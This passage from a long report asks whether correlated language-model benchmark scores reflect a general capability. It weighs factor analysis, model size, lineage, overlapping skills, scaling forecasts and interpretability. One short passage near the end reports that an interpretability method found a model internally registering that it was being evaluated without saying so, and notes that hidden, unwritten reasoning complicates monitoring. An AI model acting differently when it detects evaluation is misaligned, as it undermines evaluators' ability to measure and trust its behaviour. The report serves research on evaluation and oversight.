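Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks and extracted three factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% usual for *g* in people.

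These percentages mostly restate the correlations. If *p* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}.$$

A share of 90% from five benchmarks therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.88. The share also depends on which models are in the sample. Scores usually correlate more strongly across models from several years than across models from a single year, because newer models do better at almost everything. Two climate quantities can similarly correlate because both respond to rising greenhouse gases.

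The evidence for separate abilities can be weak too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, and suggests that the two skills are nearly independent. But some of its correlations used as few as five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.87 to 0.89.

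*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that its small set of factors changed little when the researchers used different tasks and models. Even when the factors are stable, scores on them can be too imprecise to rank individual models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used three factors for questions from six benchmarks and calculated the uncertainty in each model's rank. On each factor, all five leading models could plausibly rank first, and many of the ranges of plausible ranks spanned dozens or even hundreds of positions.

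### How much model size explains

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so size could be the shared cause θ. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

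The average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up facts in a list. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's scores from the models' parameter counts, and correlated the parts the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48.

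If size is the only thing two scores have in common, and it accounts for a share *s* of the variance in each, their correlation is *s*. To produce a correlation of 0.64, size would have to account for 64% of the variance in a typical subtask. In Kearns's fits it accounted for between 12% and 52%. The drop to 0.48 gives a similar answer. Removing size should leave a correlation of

$$\frac{0.64-s}{1-s},$$

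which equals 0.48 when *s* is about 0.31. This is a rough calculation, because the formula assumes straight-line relations, but it suggests that parameter count produces about half of the correlation.

The other half does not have to come from a general ability. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train models of the same size on different amounts of text. Ruan and colleagues estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 7.5 times as much computation as training one of the same size on 2 trillion, yet Kearns's correction would treat the two models as equal in scale.

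Kearns suspected that factor analysis and observational scaling laws both lead researchers to mistake model size for a capability, and proposed combining the two methods in a structured capabilities model. In this model, latent capabilities depend on the logarithm of model size, and each score depends on those capabilities plus its own error. Kearns also transformed the scores so that an S-shaped relation would become a straight line.

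| Version of the factor model | Shares of the largest factors in the common variance |
|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor seems to have depended at least partly on fitting straight lines to curved relations, because in the table it disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores, before adding model size. Kearns concludes instead that the factor was an illusion created by size, but size accounted for less than half of its variation.

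The fit results are also mixed. Models that left out size reproduced the correlations more closely, but models that included it did better on two measures that weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of constants.

Kearns also tested the models by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but if each result were a coin flip, it would do better on at least 12 about 18% of the time. About 70% of its advantage in average error came from a single subtask. Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

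The gap between size alone and either method that used other scores is much larger, which shows that a model's scores contain information about its performance elsewhere that its parameter count does not. Kearns acknowledges that none of this supports a causal claim.

### Common ancestry and copied training

Many of the leaderboard's models are closely related, because anyone can download a base model, train it further (fine-tuning) and submit the result. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) linked 3,360 of the 4,576 models to a known base model. Fine-tuned models inherit many of their base model's strengths and weaknesses, so the leaderboard contains far fewer independent cases than models. Kearns notes that Ilić and Gignac (2024) cut 3,862 models to 591 for their factor analysis of an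 earlier version of the leaderboard, partly to remove redundant ones.

The relation between scores also differs between base models. Jin and colleagues calculated principal components separately for the derivatives of eight common base models. Five of the bases gave nearly the same first three components, but the other three gave different ones. When the researchers hid some scores of models derived from one base, they could predict the hidden scores more accurately using only that base's other derivatives than using the entire leaderboard. A line fitted across all the models would therefore be wrong for some of them.

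Training data can also make benchmark scores correlate, but only if it differs between models. If every developer used the same web pages, those pages might raise every model's scores without making any two benchmarks correlate. A correlation could arise if some developers collected more and cleaner text on every subject, or if groups of models shared data that other groups lacked.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can pass on several strengths and weaknesses together. Suppose one teacher model is good at both law and chess, and another is poor at both. If ten models are trained on each teacher's outputs, law and chess scores will correlate almost perfectly across the twenty, even if knowing law does nothing for chess. Further training one of them on legal texts alone would improve its law score without changing its chess score. In the shared-cause equations,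 this effect is the term cov(*u*, *v*), which also arises when climate models share copied formulas.

### Many overlapping skills

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, realised by 1914 that correlated test scores do not require a general ability. In his "bonds" model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

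Four invented benchmarks and four independent skills are enough to show the effect. Each skill varies by the same amount across models, and a benchmark score is the sum of the skills it uses.

| Benchmark | Reading the question | Recalling facts | Arithmetic | Keeping track of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

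Each benchmark uses three skills and shares two of them with any other benchmark, so every correlation is 2/3. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 2/3)/4, or 75%, of the variance. A model with a single general factor also fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.82 for every benchmark, even though no skill affects all four benchmarks.

The first component in this example is proportional to the sum of the four skills. It describes a model's overall level, but nothing inside the model corresponds to it apart from the skills themselves. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that psychologists call a factor "reflective" if it is a real attribute that causes the scores, and "formative" if it is a consequence of them.

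The distinction affects predictions for new tasks. Suppose one model's skills, in the order of the table, are 2, 0, 0 and 0 units above average, and another's are 0.5 each. Both have an average benchmark score of 1.5, so they have the same value on the first component. But on a new task that needs only arithmetic, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.5. A task that needs only a fifth skill, unrelated to the other four, would not correlate with the benchmarks.

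*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the correlations in the bonds model as essentially a measurement artifact that would vanish if each test measured only its intended attribute. Such tests seem impossible to make. A mathematics benchmark, for example, also tests whether a language model can read the question and give its answer in the required form.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the idea, and the later article *Measuring mental capacity* shows that the bonds model and the *g* model are statistically indistinguishable. Tredoux (2025) is less favourable, arguing that the bonds model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point and that Thomson himself declined to present it as a description of how the mind physically works. This criticism matters less when predicting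 the effect of a change. If a developer improves arithmetic in the example, scores rise on A, C and D but not on B, whereas an increase in a general ability would raise all four.

Critics have also pointed out that some narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Some apparently unrelated tests also correlate more strongly than related ones. These objections come from human data and may not apply to language models.

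*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests how evaluators might use the scores to distinguish the two accounts. With one general factor and no measurement error, every model's scores would lie on a single straight line, whereas in the four-skill example they would spread out in four dimensions. Errors specific to each benchmark also push scores off the line, so correlations alone can't distinguish the accounts. Evaluators could reduce that problem by retesting the same models on new questions of the same kind, which is much easier with language models than with people.

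### Skills that help one another grow

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another explanation, in which skills start out unrelated and become correlated by supporting one another's growth. A better memory, for example, helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers borrowed their equation from the study of ecosystems:

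$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+\frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j.$$

The first term makes skill x_i grow at a rate set by a_i until it reaches K_i, the limit it would have on its own. The second adds the help it gets from other skills, and M_ij is the strength of the help from skill *j*. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j.$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. They drew the limits K_i independently, so nobody had a general ability, and set every M_ij to 0.05. Solving the 16 equations for the finished skills gives

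$$x_i=\frac{K_i+0.2\,(K_1+\dots+K_{16})}{1.05}.$$

The sum in brackets is the same for all 16 of a person's skills, so the skills correlate. If each K has a variance of 1, the numerator has a variance of 2.04, and the numerators for two skills have a covariance of 1.04. The correlation is therefore 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. The correlations in the simulation were also close to 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted the data well.

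Van der Maas and colleagues point out that two people may have equally high scores for different reasons, one because of a high limit for memory and the other because of a high limit for language. If so, looking for the physical basis of *g* would be a mistake. They also note that mutualism and the one-factor model imply exactly the same correlations in cases such as this simulation.

Repeated measurements can distinguish between the accounts. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started out better at either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other. A mutualism model described these changes better than a *g* model did. The comparable data for language models would be scores at several points during training,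 not the final scores that leaderboards publish.

### Finding causal order in the scores

Jin and colleagues tried to recover causes from leaderboard scores by comparing models fine-tuned from different bases. Suppose there are two capabilities, and the first affects the second:

$$z_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=w z_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent influences, such as different kinds of fine-tuning data. Within one group of models, a correlation between z₁ and z₂ fits an effect in the opposite direction equally well.

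Suppose *w* is 0.3 among the derivatives of one base and 0.8 among those of another. Rearranging the equations gives ε₂ = z₂ − 0.3z₁ for the first base and z₂ − 0.8z₁ for the second, while ε₁ = z₁ for both. If z₂ affected z₁ instead, the formula for ε₁ would change from base to base and the formula for ε₂ would stay the same. Comparing the bases can therefore reveal whether z₁ affects z₂ or the reverse. To estimate the formulas from benchmark scores, Jin and colleagues used independent component analysis, a method for finding combinations of scores that vary independently of one another.

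A more robust version of this method, applied to more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks, produced a causal order that runs from general problem-solving to following instructions, then to mathematical reasoning. This result depends on three assumptions.

1. The benchmarks measure the capabilities in the same way for every base, and each score is a weighted sum of capabilities. Jin and colleagues limited the analysis to bases whose principal components looked alike. The final four were two versions of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3, so they represent only two lineages.
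2. The same capabilities affect one another in every base, although the strength of the effects may differ.
3. The influences on different capabilities are nearly independent. A skilled team with good data might improve problem-solving and mathematics together, and the method could mistake this for an effect of one on the other. It tolerates some dependence and selects the solution that needs the least, but the true dependence could be larger.

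Even if the causal order is correct, learning to follow instructions could raise a model's mathematics score without improving its mathematical ability. Jin and colleagues note that solving mathematical problems often requires precise formatting, so the model may simply lose fewer marks for badly formatted answers.

### What correlations can and cannot settle

Correlations can rule out some simple explanations. The strong positive correlations in nearly every sample contradict the view, which *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes to many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. Kearns's data also make it unlikely that parameter count is the only common cause. Where a relation has correctly predicted results for later models, as in the test by Ruan and colleagues, it is reasonable to use that relation for similar models.

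The remaining explanations can all fit the same table of correlations, but they imply different results when only one thing changes, such as when a developer improves a model's arithmetic with targeted training and leaves everything else alone.

| Explanation of the correlation | Expected effect on other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One general ability | None, unless the training also raises the general ability |
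| Size or total training | Almost none, since both hardly change |
| Shared ancestry or distillation | None, since the skills only happened to be inherited together |
| Overlapping skills | Gains on benchmarks that use arithmetic |
| Skills that help one another | Gains that spread to other skills as training continues |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. For the next model in an established series, an evaluator may not need to know how much each contributes, because size, data and skills will probably improve together as they did before. Not knowing is riskier with a small model that a developer has trained heavily on mathematics. A line fitted to ordinary models would predict from its high mathematics score that it also does well in law or medicine, even if the training improved neither.

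## What a causal account of a language-model capability would say

Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark and model B answers 60%. An evaluator expects A to be better at checking a company's accounts too, which neither model has tried. To justify this expectation, the evaluator must explain why A scores higher and why the same difference should matter for the accounts. In the shared-cause equations, that means identifying θ, the attribute in which the models differ, and showing that it affects both X and Y.

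A causal account has to explain why models differ, as well as how one model solves a problem. Every language model splits text into tokens and could not add without doing so, but if A and B split text the same way, tokenization explains none of the gap between them. Climate scientists had the same difficulty with brightening clouds, which every climate model simulated.

### What it means to have a capability

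In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a strict standard for psychological tests. Under this standard, a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores (as summarised in Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). A mercury thermometer meets the standard because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury expand.

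High correlations do not meet this standard. In the earlier example with four benchmarks and four independent skills, a single general factor fitted the scores perfectly, even though no skill affected every benchmark. The models had no general ability, so the benchmarks could not be valid tests of one.

Even a valid test may predict little. Borsboom's conditions concern the attribute's effect on the score, which is *a* in the shared-cause equations, but predicting performance on an untested task also requires *b*, the attribute's effect on that task. A benchmark could measure arithmetic perfectly and still poorly predict how well a model checks a company's accounts, if most of that work consists of noticing missing invoices.

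Freiesleben thinks the causal standard is too strict for research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to stop speaking of capabilities altogether, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. Equating a capability with behaviour would not help either, because success on one kind of task does not cause success on another.

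Freiesleben prefers an approach that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. They defined a psychological attribute by its place in a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other attributes and to observable things. To study reasoning, researchers could start from an established theory of human abilities in which reasoning is a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. They would expect reasoning scores to rise with working memory but to be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

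Researchers would write down these expectations before building benchmarks for the separate tasks. They would then combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether the predicted correlations hold across many models. If they did not, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

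This would be much better than naming a benchmark "reasoning" and reporting one score. It also suits language models, which can take far more tests than any human volunteer. But Borsboom objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. However, a real causal structure doesn't always produce such correlations. In the hypothetical climate models P, Q and R, the same process raised both X and Y within every model, yet the correlation across the models was zero.

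A more serious problem is that researchers may not be able to tell from a network of correlations when those correlations will stop holding. Suppose reasoning and working memory correlate at 0.8 across existing models, and a developer finds a way to double a new model's working memory without changing anything else. Reasoning will improve if memory supports it, but not if the two scores rose together only because both benefit from more training. The correlation is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could derive a prediction by adding a law to the network that more memory improves reasoning, but that law is a causal claim, and correlations alone would not establish it.

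To predict how a model will perform on an untested task, an evaluator needs to know which changes to the model would alter both its test score and its performance on that task. The dispute over whether models "really" reason matters less for this prediction than it may seem.

### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have also analysed human abilities in conditional terms. Roughly, a person can swim if they would swim when they tried. We can say that a language model "tries" to do a task when aiming at that task best explains its output. This use of the word implies nothing about minds or intentions. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds whenever it tries under some suitable conditions, including the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each token.

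An evaluator can test the explanation by changing the input. Suppose a model replies 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to 58, while rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave it at 57. A model told to answer 57 to everything would still answer 57 when the number changed. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 would often change its answer when only the wording changed. The evaluator excludes answers produced in either of these ways before counting successes.

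This view separates a capability from any one display of it. A confusing prompt can lower a model's score, and memorised answers can raise it, while the capability stays the same. However, we can know that a model would succeed if it tried without knowing what makes it succeed, just as we can know that a glass would break if dropped without knowing its structure. The view helps us interpret answers a model has already given, but it provides little basis for forecasting answers to a new kind of task.

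*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, takes a step towards a forecast. It defines capability by what happens when an experimenter intervenes on the steps a task depends on. The experimenter measures the model's success when it is given no help, correct results for the earlier steps, or false ones.

Suppose a model has to read two values from a chart and calculate the growth between them. It succeeds 50% of the time unaided, 90% of the time with the correct values in the prompt, and 15% of the time with wrong values. Most of its failures come from reading the chart, so better vision should help much more than extra training in arithmetic. This conclusion depends on having identified the earlier steps correctly, and the method doesn't explain how the model performs each step.

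### From training loss to accuracy

One candidate for a fuller account starts with training. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. More training lowers the loss, which should raise the probabilities of correct answers and therefore accuracy.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined the later part of this chain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

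1. Find the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that their shares add up to one.
3. Mark the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

They measured how closely the result of each step followed training computation. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After the division in step 2, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the shares into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

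The predictability disappears because steps 2 and 3 depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right option a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.005, and spreads the rest over other text. The right option's share is 0.01/0.015, or 67%, so the model scores a point. A larger model gives the right option 0.10 and the wrong one 0.20. Its probability for the right option is ten times higher, but that option's share falls to 33%, so the model doesn't score.

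Real models can behave like this because they often learn which answers are plausible while they learn which one is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but at any given probability for the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude. The effects of these differences need not cancel when results are averaged over a benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them comes close to overtaking the right one. They suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately, though nobody knew whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

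An earlier link, from average loss to the probabilities on a particular benchmark, is also weak. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual curves assume average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. Two models could have the same average loss even though one predicts legal text better and the other predicts code better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

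The training data may explain much of this. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), other researchers found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even the method of splitting text into tokens, provided that the data stay the same. This finding is useful because it gives a condition under which the relation should hold. Training after the main phase also complicates the relation. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), teaching a model to follow instructions or match people's preferences can change its task performance substantially without changing the amount of computation used in the main phase.

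The chain can fail in many ways, so its mixed record is unsurprising. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a linear relation after a suitable transformation. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### Better forecasts without a better explanation

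Forecasters can also skip the intermediate steps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy *Q* directly from training computation *C*:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose ten times as much computation halves the left-hand side. A model with 50% accuracy would then improve to √0.5, or 71%, with ten times the computation and to 84% with a hundred times.

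The forecasts kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed and covered models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. The direct curve extrapolated better than a two-stage forecast, in which errors from the first stage carry over into the second. But it explains less, because it has no intermediate quantity to check if the developer changes the data and the forecast fails.

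A different difficulty arises when small models score almost zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made benchmarks easier by degrees. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, hid some of its words, or mixed a stronger model's predictions into those of the model under test. In its simplest form, their formula is

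$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *C* is now the logarithm of computation to base 10, and *H* is the amount of help. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing the model half the solution adds 3 to the sum in brackets. A model without help would need 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much computation to gain as much.

After fitting the relation to models given various amounts of help, they set *H* to zero to forecast a larger model's unaided score. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve. In one case, the forecast was within 3 points of the actual score for a model with 1,000 times as much computation as the largest one in the fit.

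Supplying part of a solution is an intervention, so the result is more than another correlation. But it does not show that hints and training improve the same internal process. More training might teach a model to find a method by itself, while a hint lets it follow a method someone else found. If so, the amount of training that has the same effect as a given hint could change if a developer trained models in a new way.

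The chain from loss to accuracy is incomplete as a causal account because it does not explain how training changes the options' probabilities for particular questions, which is the uncertain part. The steps from those probabilities to accuracy are definitions, so they hold for every model. Loss is much like λ in the one-box climate model, where λ combined clouds, snow and everything else in one number. For an untested multiple-choice task, an evaluator can at least calculate the probabilities of the listed answers, but a task such as maintaining unfamiliar software for a month has no list of answers.

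### Skills that arrive one at a time

Another account divides a capability into separate skills. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. A simple calculation shows how learning in discrete units is compatible with the smooth fall of loss during training.

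Suppose skill number *k* is useful in a share of the training text proportional to k^−(1+α), so that later skills matter less and less often. Each skill, once learned, lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is useful. After a model has learned the first *n* skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If α is 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. The total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps. A task that depends on one rare skill would still go from failure to success suddenly.

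Most interesting tasks need several skills at once. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal developed a theory in 2023 that links each piece of text to the set of skills needed to understand it. They argued that as loss falls, models become competent at larger combinations of skills. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000, so a model that handles most of these combinations can't have seen an example of each.

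This account predicts that a model will succeed at an untested task if it has every skill the task requires and can combine them. As in the earlier four-skill example, improving one skill should help only on tasks that use it, and on all of them.

The account still needs a list of skills. Arithmetic might be one skill, or addition and multiplication might be separate skills, or each might consist of hundreds of smaller rules. If researchers divide skills until the list fits the scores, the account will fit any result and therefore predict nothing. They need to identify the skills without using scores from the task they want to predict.

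It is also hard to tell a new skill from gradual improvement in old ones. Suppose a model must get all five independent steps of a task right.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its performance on the whole task seems to jump suddenly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) studies this ambiguity in models trained with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. To exclude lucky guesses, it counts a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success is clearly above zero. When a model fails 128 times in a row, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%.

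A limit of 2.3% does not rule out the model in the top row. That model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so a tester would probably conclude that it lacked the capability, although it had already partly learned every step. The smooth curves that van Adrichem and colleagues found at each level of help suggest gradual improvement, but they are averages over many problems, each of which could still depend on a skill that a model either has or lacks.

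### Two ways to add

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, whereas neither loss nor a list of skills explains how a model computes an answer. The parts include neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in their input, and attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a step. If researchers found a circuit for a capability and showed that differences in it caused differences in scores, the capability would meet both of Borsboom's conditions.

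Addition shows what a causal account could contribute. A hypothetical model G uses the general procedure children learn at school. It adds the digits from right to left, carrying a one when necessary, and has a 99.5% chance of handling each digit correctly.

Another model, R, combines two narrow rules. One gives the last digit of the sum, and the other gives a rough estimate, a range about a tenth as wide as the sum. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 produce a 5, and the estimate might put the sum between 90 and 99. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so R gets the right answer without carrying.

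For 3,642 + 5,917, the last digit is 9, but the range now contains about 950 numbers, and roughly 95 of them end in 9. If R picks one of those 95 at random, it has about a 1% chance of picking 9,559.

| Digits in each number | Accuracy of G | Accuracy of R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | About 100% |
| 3 | 98.5% | About 10% |
| 4 | 98% | About 1% |
| 20 | 90% | Almost 0% |

The figures for R assume sums near 95, 950 and so on. A benchmark of two-digit sums would rank R slightly above G, and no statistical analysis of those scores could reveal how differently the models will do on longer sums. Someone who knew their procedures could predict the difference without testing any long sums. They could also see that the benchmark is a poor choice of X because it doesn't vary with the number of digits the procedure can handle, which controls Y.

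Researchers have found related mechanisms in real models. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and their combined effect favoured the correct answer. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described models that add using trigonometry. The models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hands of a clock, and add by rotating those positions.

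The two descriptions may be compatible, because neurons with narrow functions could carry out parts of a more systematic calculation. Like R's first rule, a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit of a sum but no information about its size. A second circle that repeats every hundred gives the last two digits. Whether such a model adds "generally" is a matter of degree, since it might work perfectly up to some number of digits and fail beyond it.

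A failure on long sums would not prove that a model lacks the general procedure either. G gets about one in ten 20-digit sums wrong through small errors, and a real model may also lose its place in a long row of digits. If the model writes out each carry or uses a calculator, part of the procedure takes place outside the network, and the account has to include that part. Experiments that disable or retrain the suspected parts can help distinguish these possibilities.

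An account of one model doesn't explain the differences across an ensemble. Two models could get equal scores using different circuits. To explain a correlation between benchmark scores and performance on an untested task, researchers would have to find the relevant mechanism in many models, measure how well developed it is in each, and show that its development affects both the scores and performance on the task. Climate scientists did something close to this for snow when they linked the feedback in 25 models to the brightness of snow-covered land.

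### What interpretability can supply in late 2026

Nobody can yet give a causal account of a broad capability such as reasoning or programming, and some leading teams have moved away from trying. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value.

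Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is still trying to explain models, including at other levels of abstraction.

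One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may record less of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the written steps could miss much of the process that produced the score.

A full causal account is difficult even for very small networks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a model with a single layer, while large models have dozens. They describe the hope of reading a network's connections like a computer program. One obstacle is that a network may contain strong connections between parts that are never active together, or connections that do nothing useful. A diagram of all the connections would then include steps that the model does not perform.

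Researchers have often assumed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, which would make it a poor unit of explanation. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues instead that most neurons are understandable. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as a single job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and help predict when they respond.

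Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure conflicts less with Cammarata's than it seems to, because someone could know the main function of 90% of the neurons and still understand very little of how they interact, which matters most for a causal account of a capability.

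*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in writing, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description preserves enough information. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this.

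Such a description is not a mechanism. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to explain faithfully. These descriptions could still help with the conditional view of capability. If the internal activity indicates that a model recognises a benchmark question and recalls its answer, an evaluator has a reason not to count that answer as evidence of skill.

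An explanation also doesn't have to cover the whole network to be useful. DeAngelis and colleagues traced only about a third of the spread in rainfall projections to the absorption of sunlight, which was enough to identify an error that modellers could correct. If an evaluator could show that one model beats another on a mathematics benchmark mainly because it makes fewer mistakes when carrying digits, that would support a prediction that it will also add up a company's accounts more accurately, but not that it will notice a missing invoice.

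## Testing a causal account of a capability

If carrying errors explain why model B trails model A in mathematics, training B to carry digits correctly should close most of the gap. Researchers can often run this test because they can alter a language model and retest it within days. Most checks that climate scientists use have a counterpart for benchmarks.

| Step for a benchmark | Closest counterpart in climate science |
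|---|---|
| Trace the spread to particular items and skills | Tracing the snow feedback to the brightness of snowy land |
| Equalise the models' preparation | Dividing temperature fluctuations by each model's weather noise |
| Intervene inside a model | Switching off convection schemes |
| Intervene in training | Changing a few constants in one climate model |
| Predict beyond the test | Predicting a hidden or newer model |
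| Check in use | Measuring clouds near Barbados |

### Trace the spread

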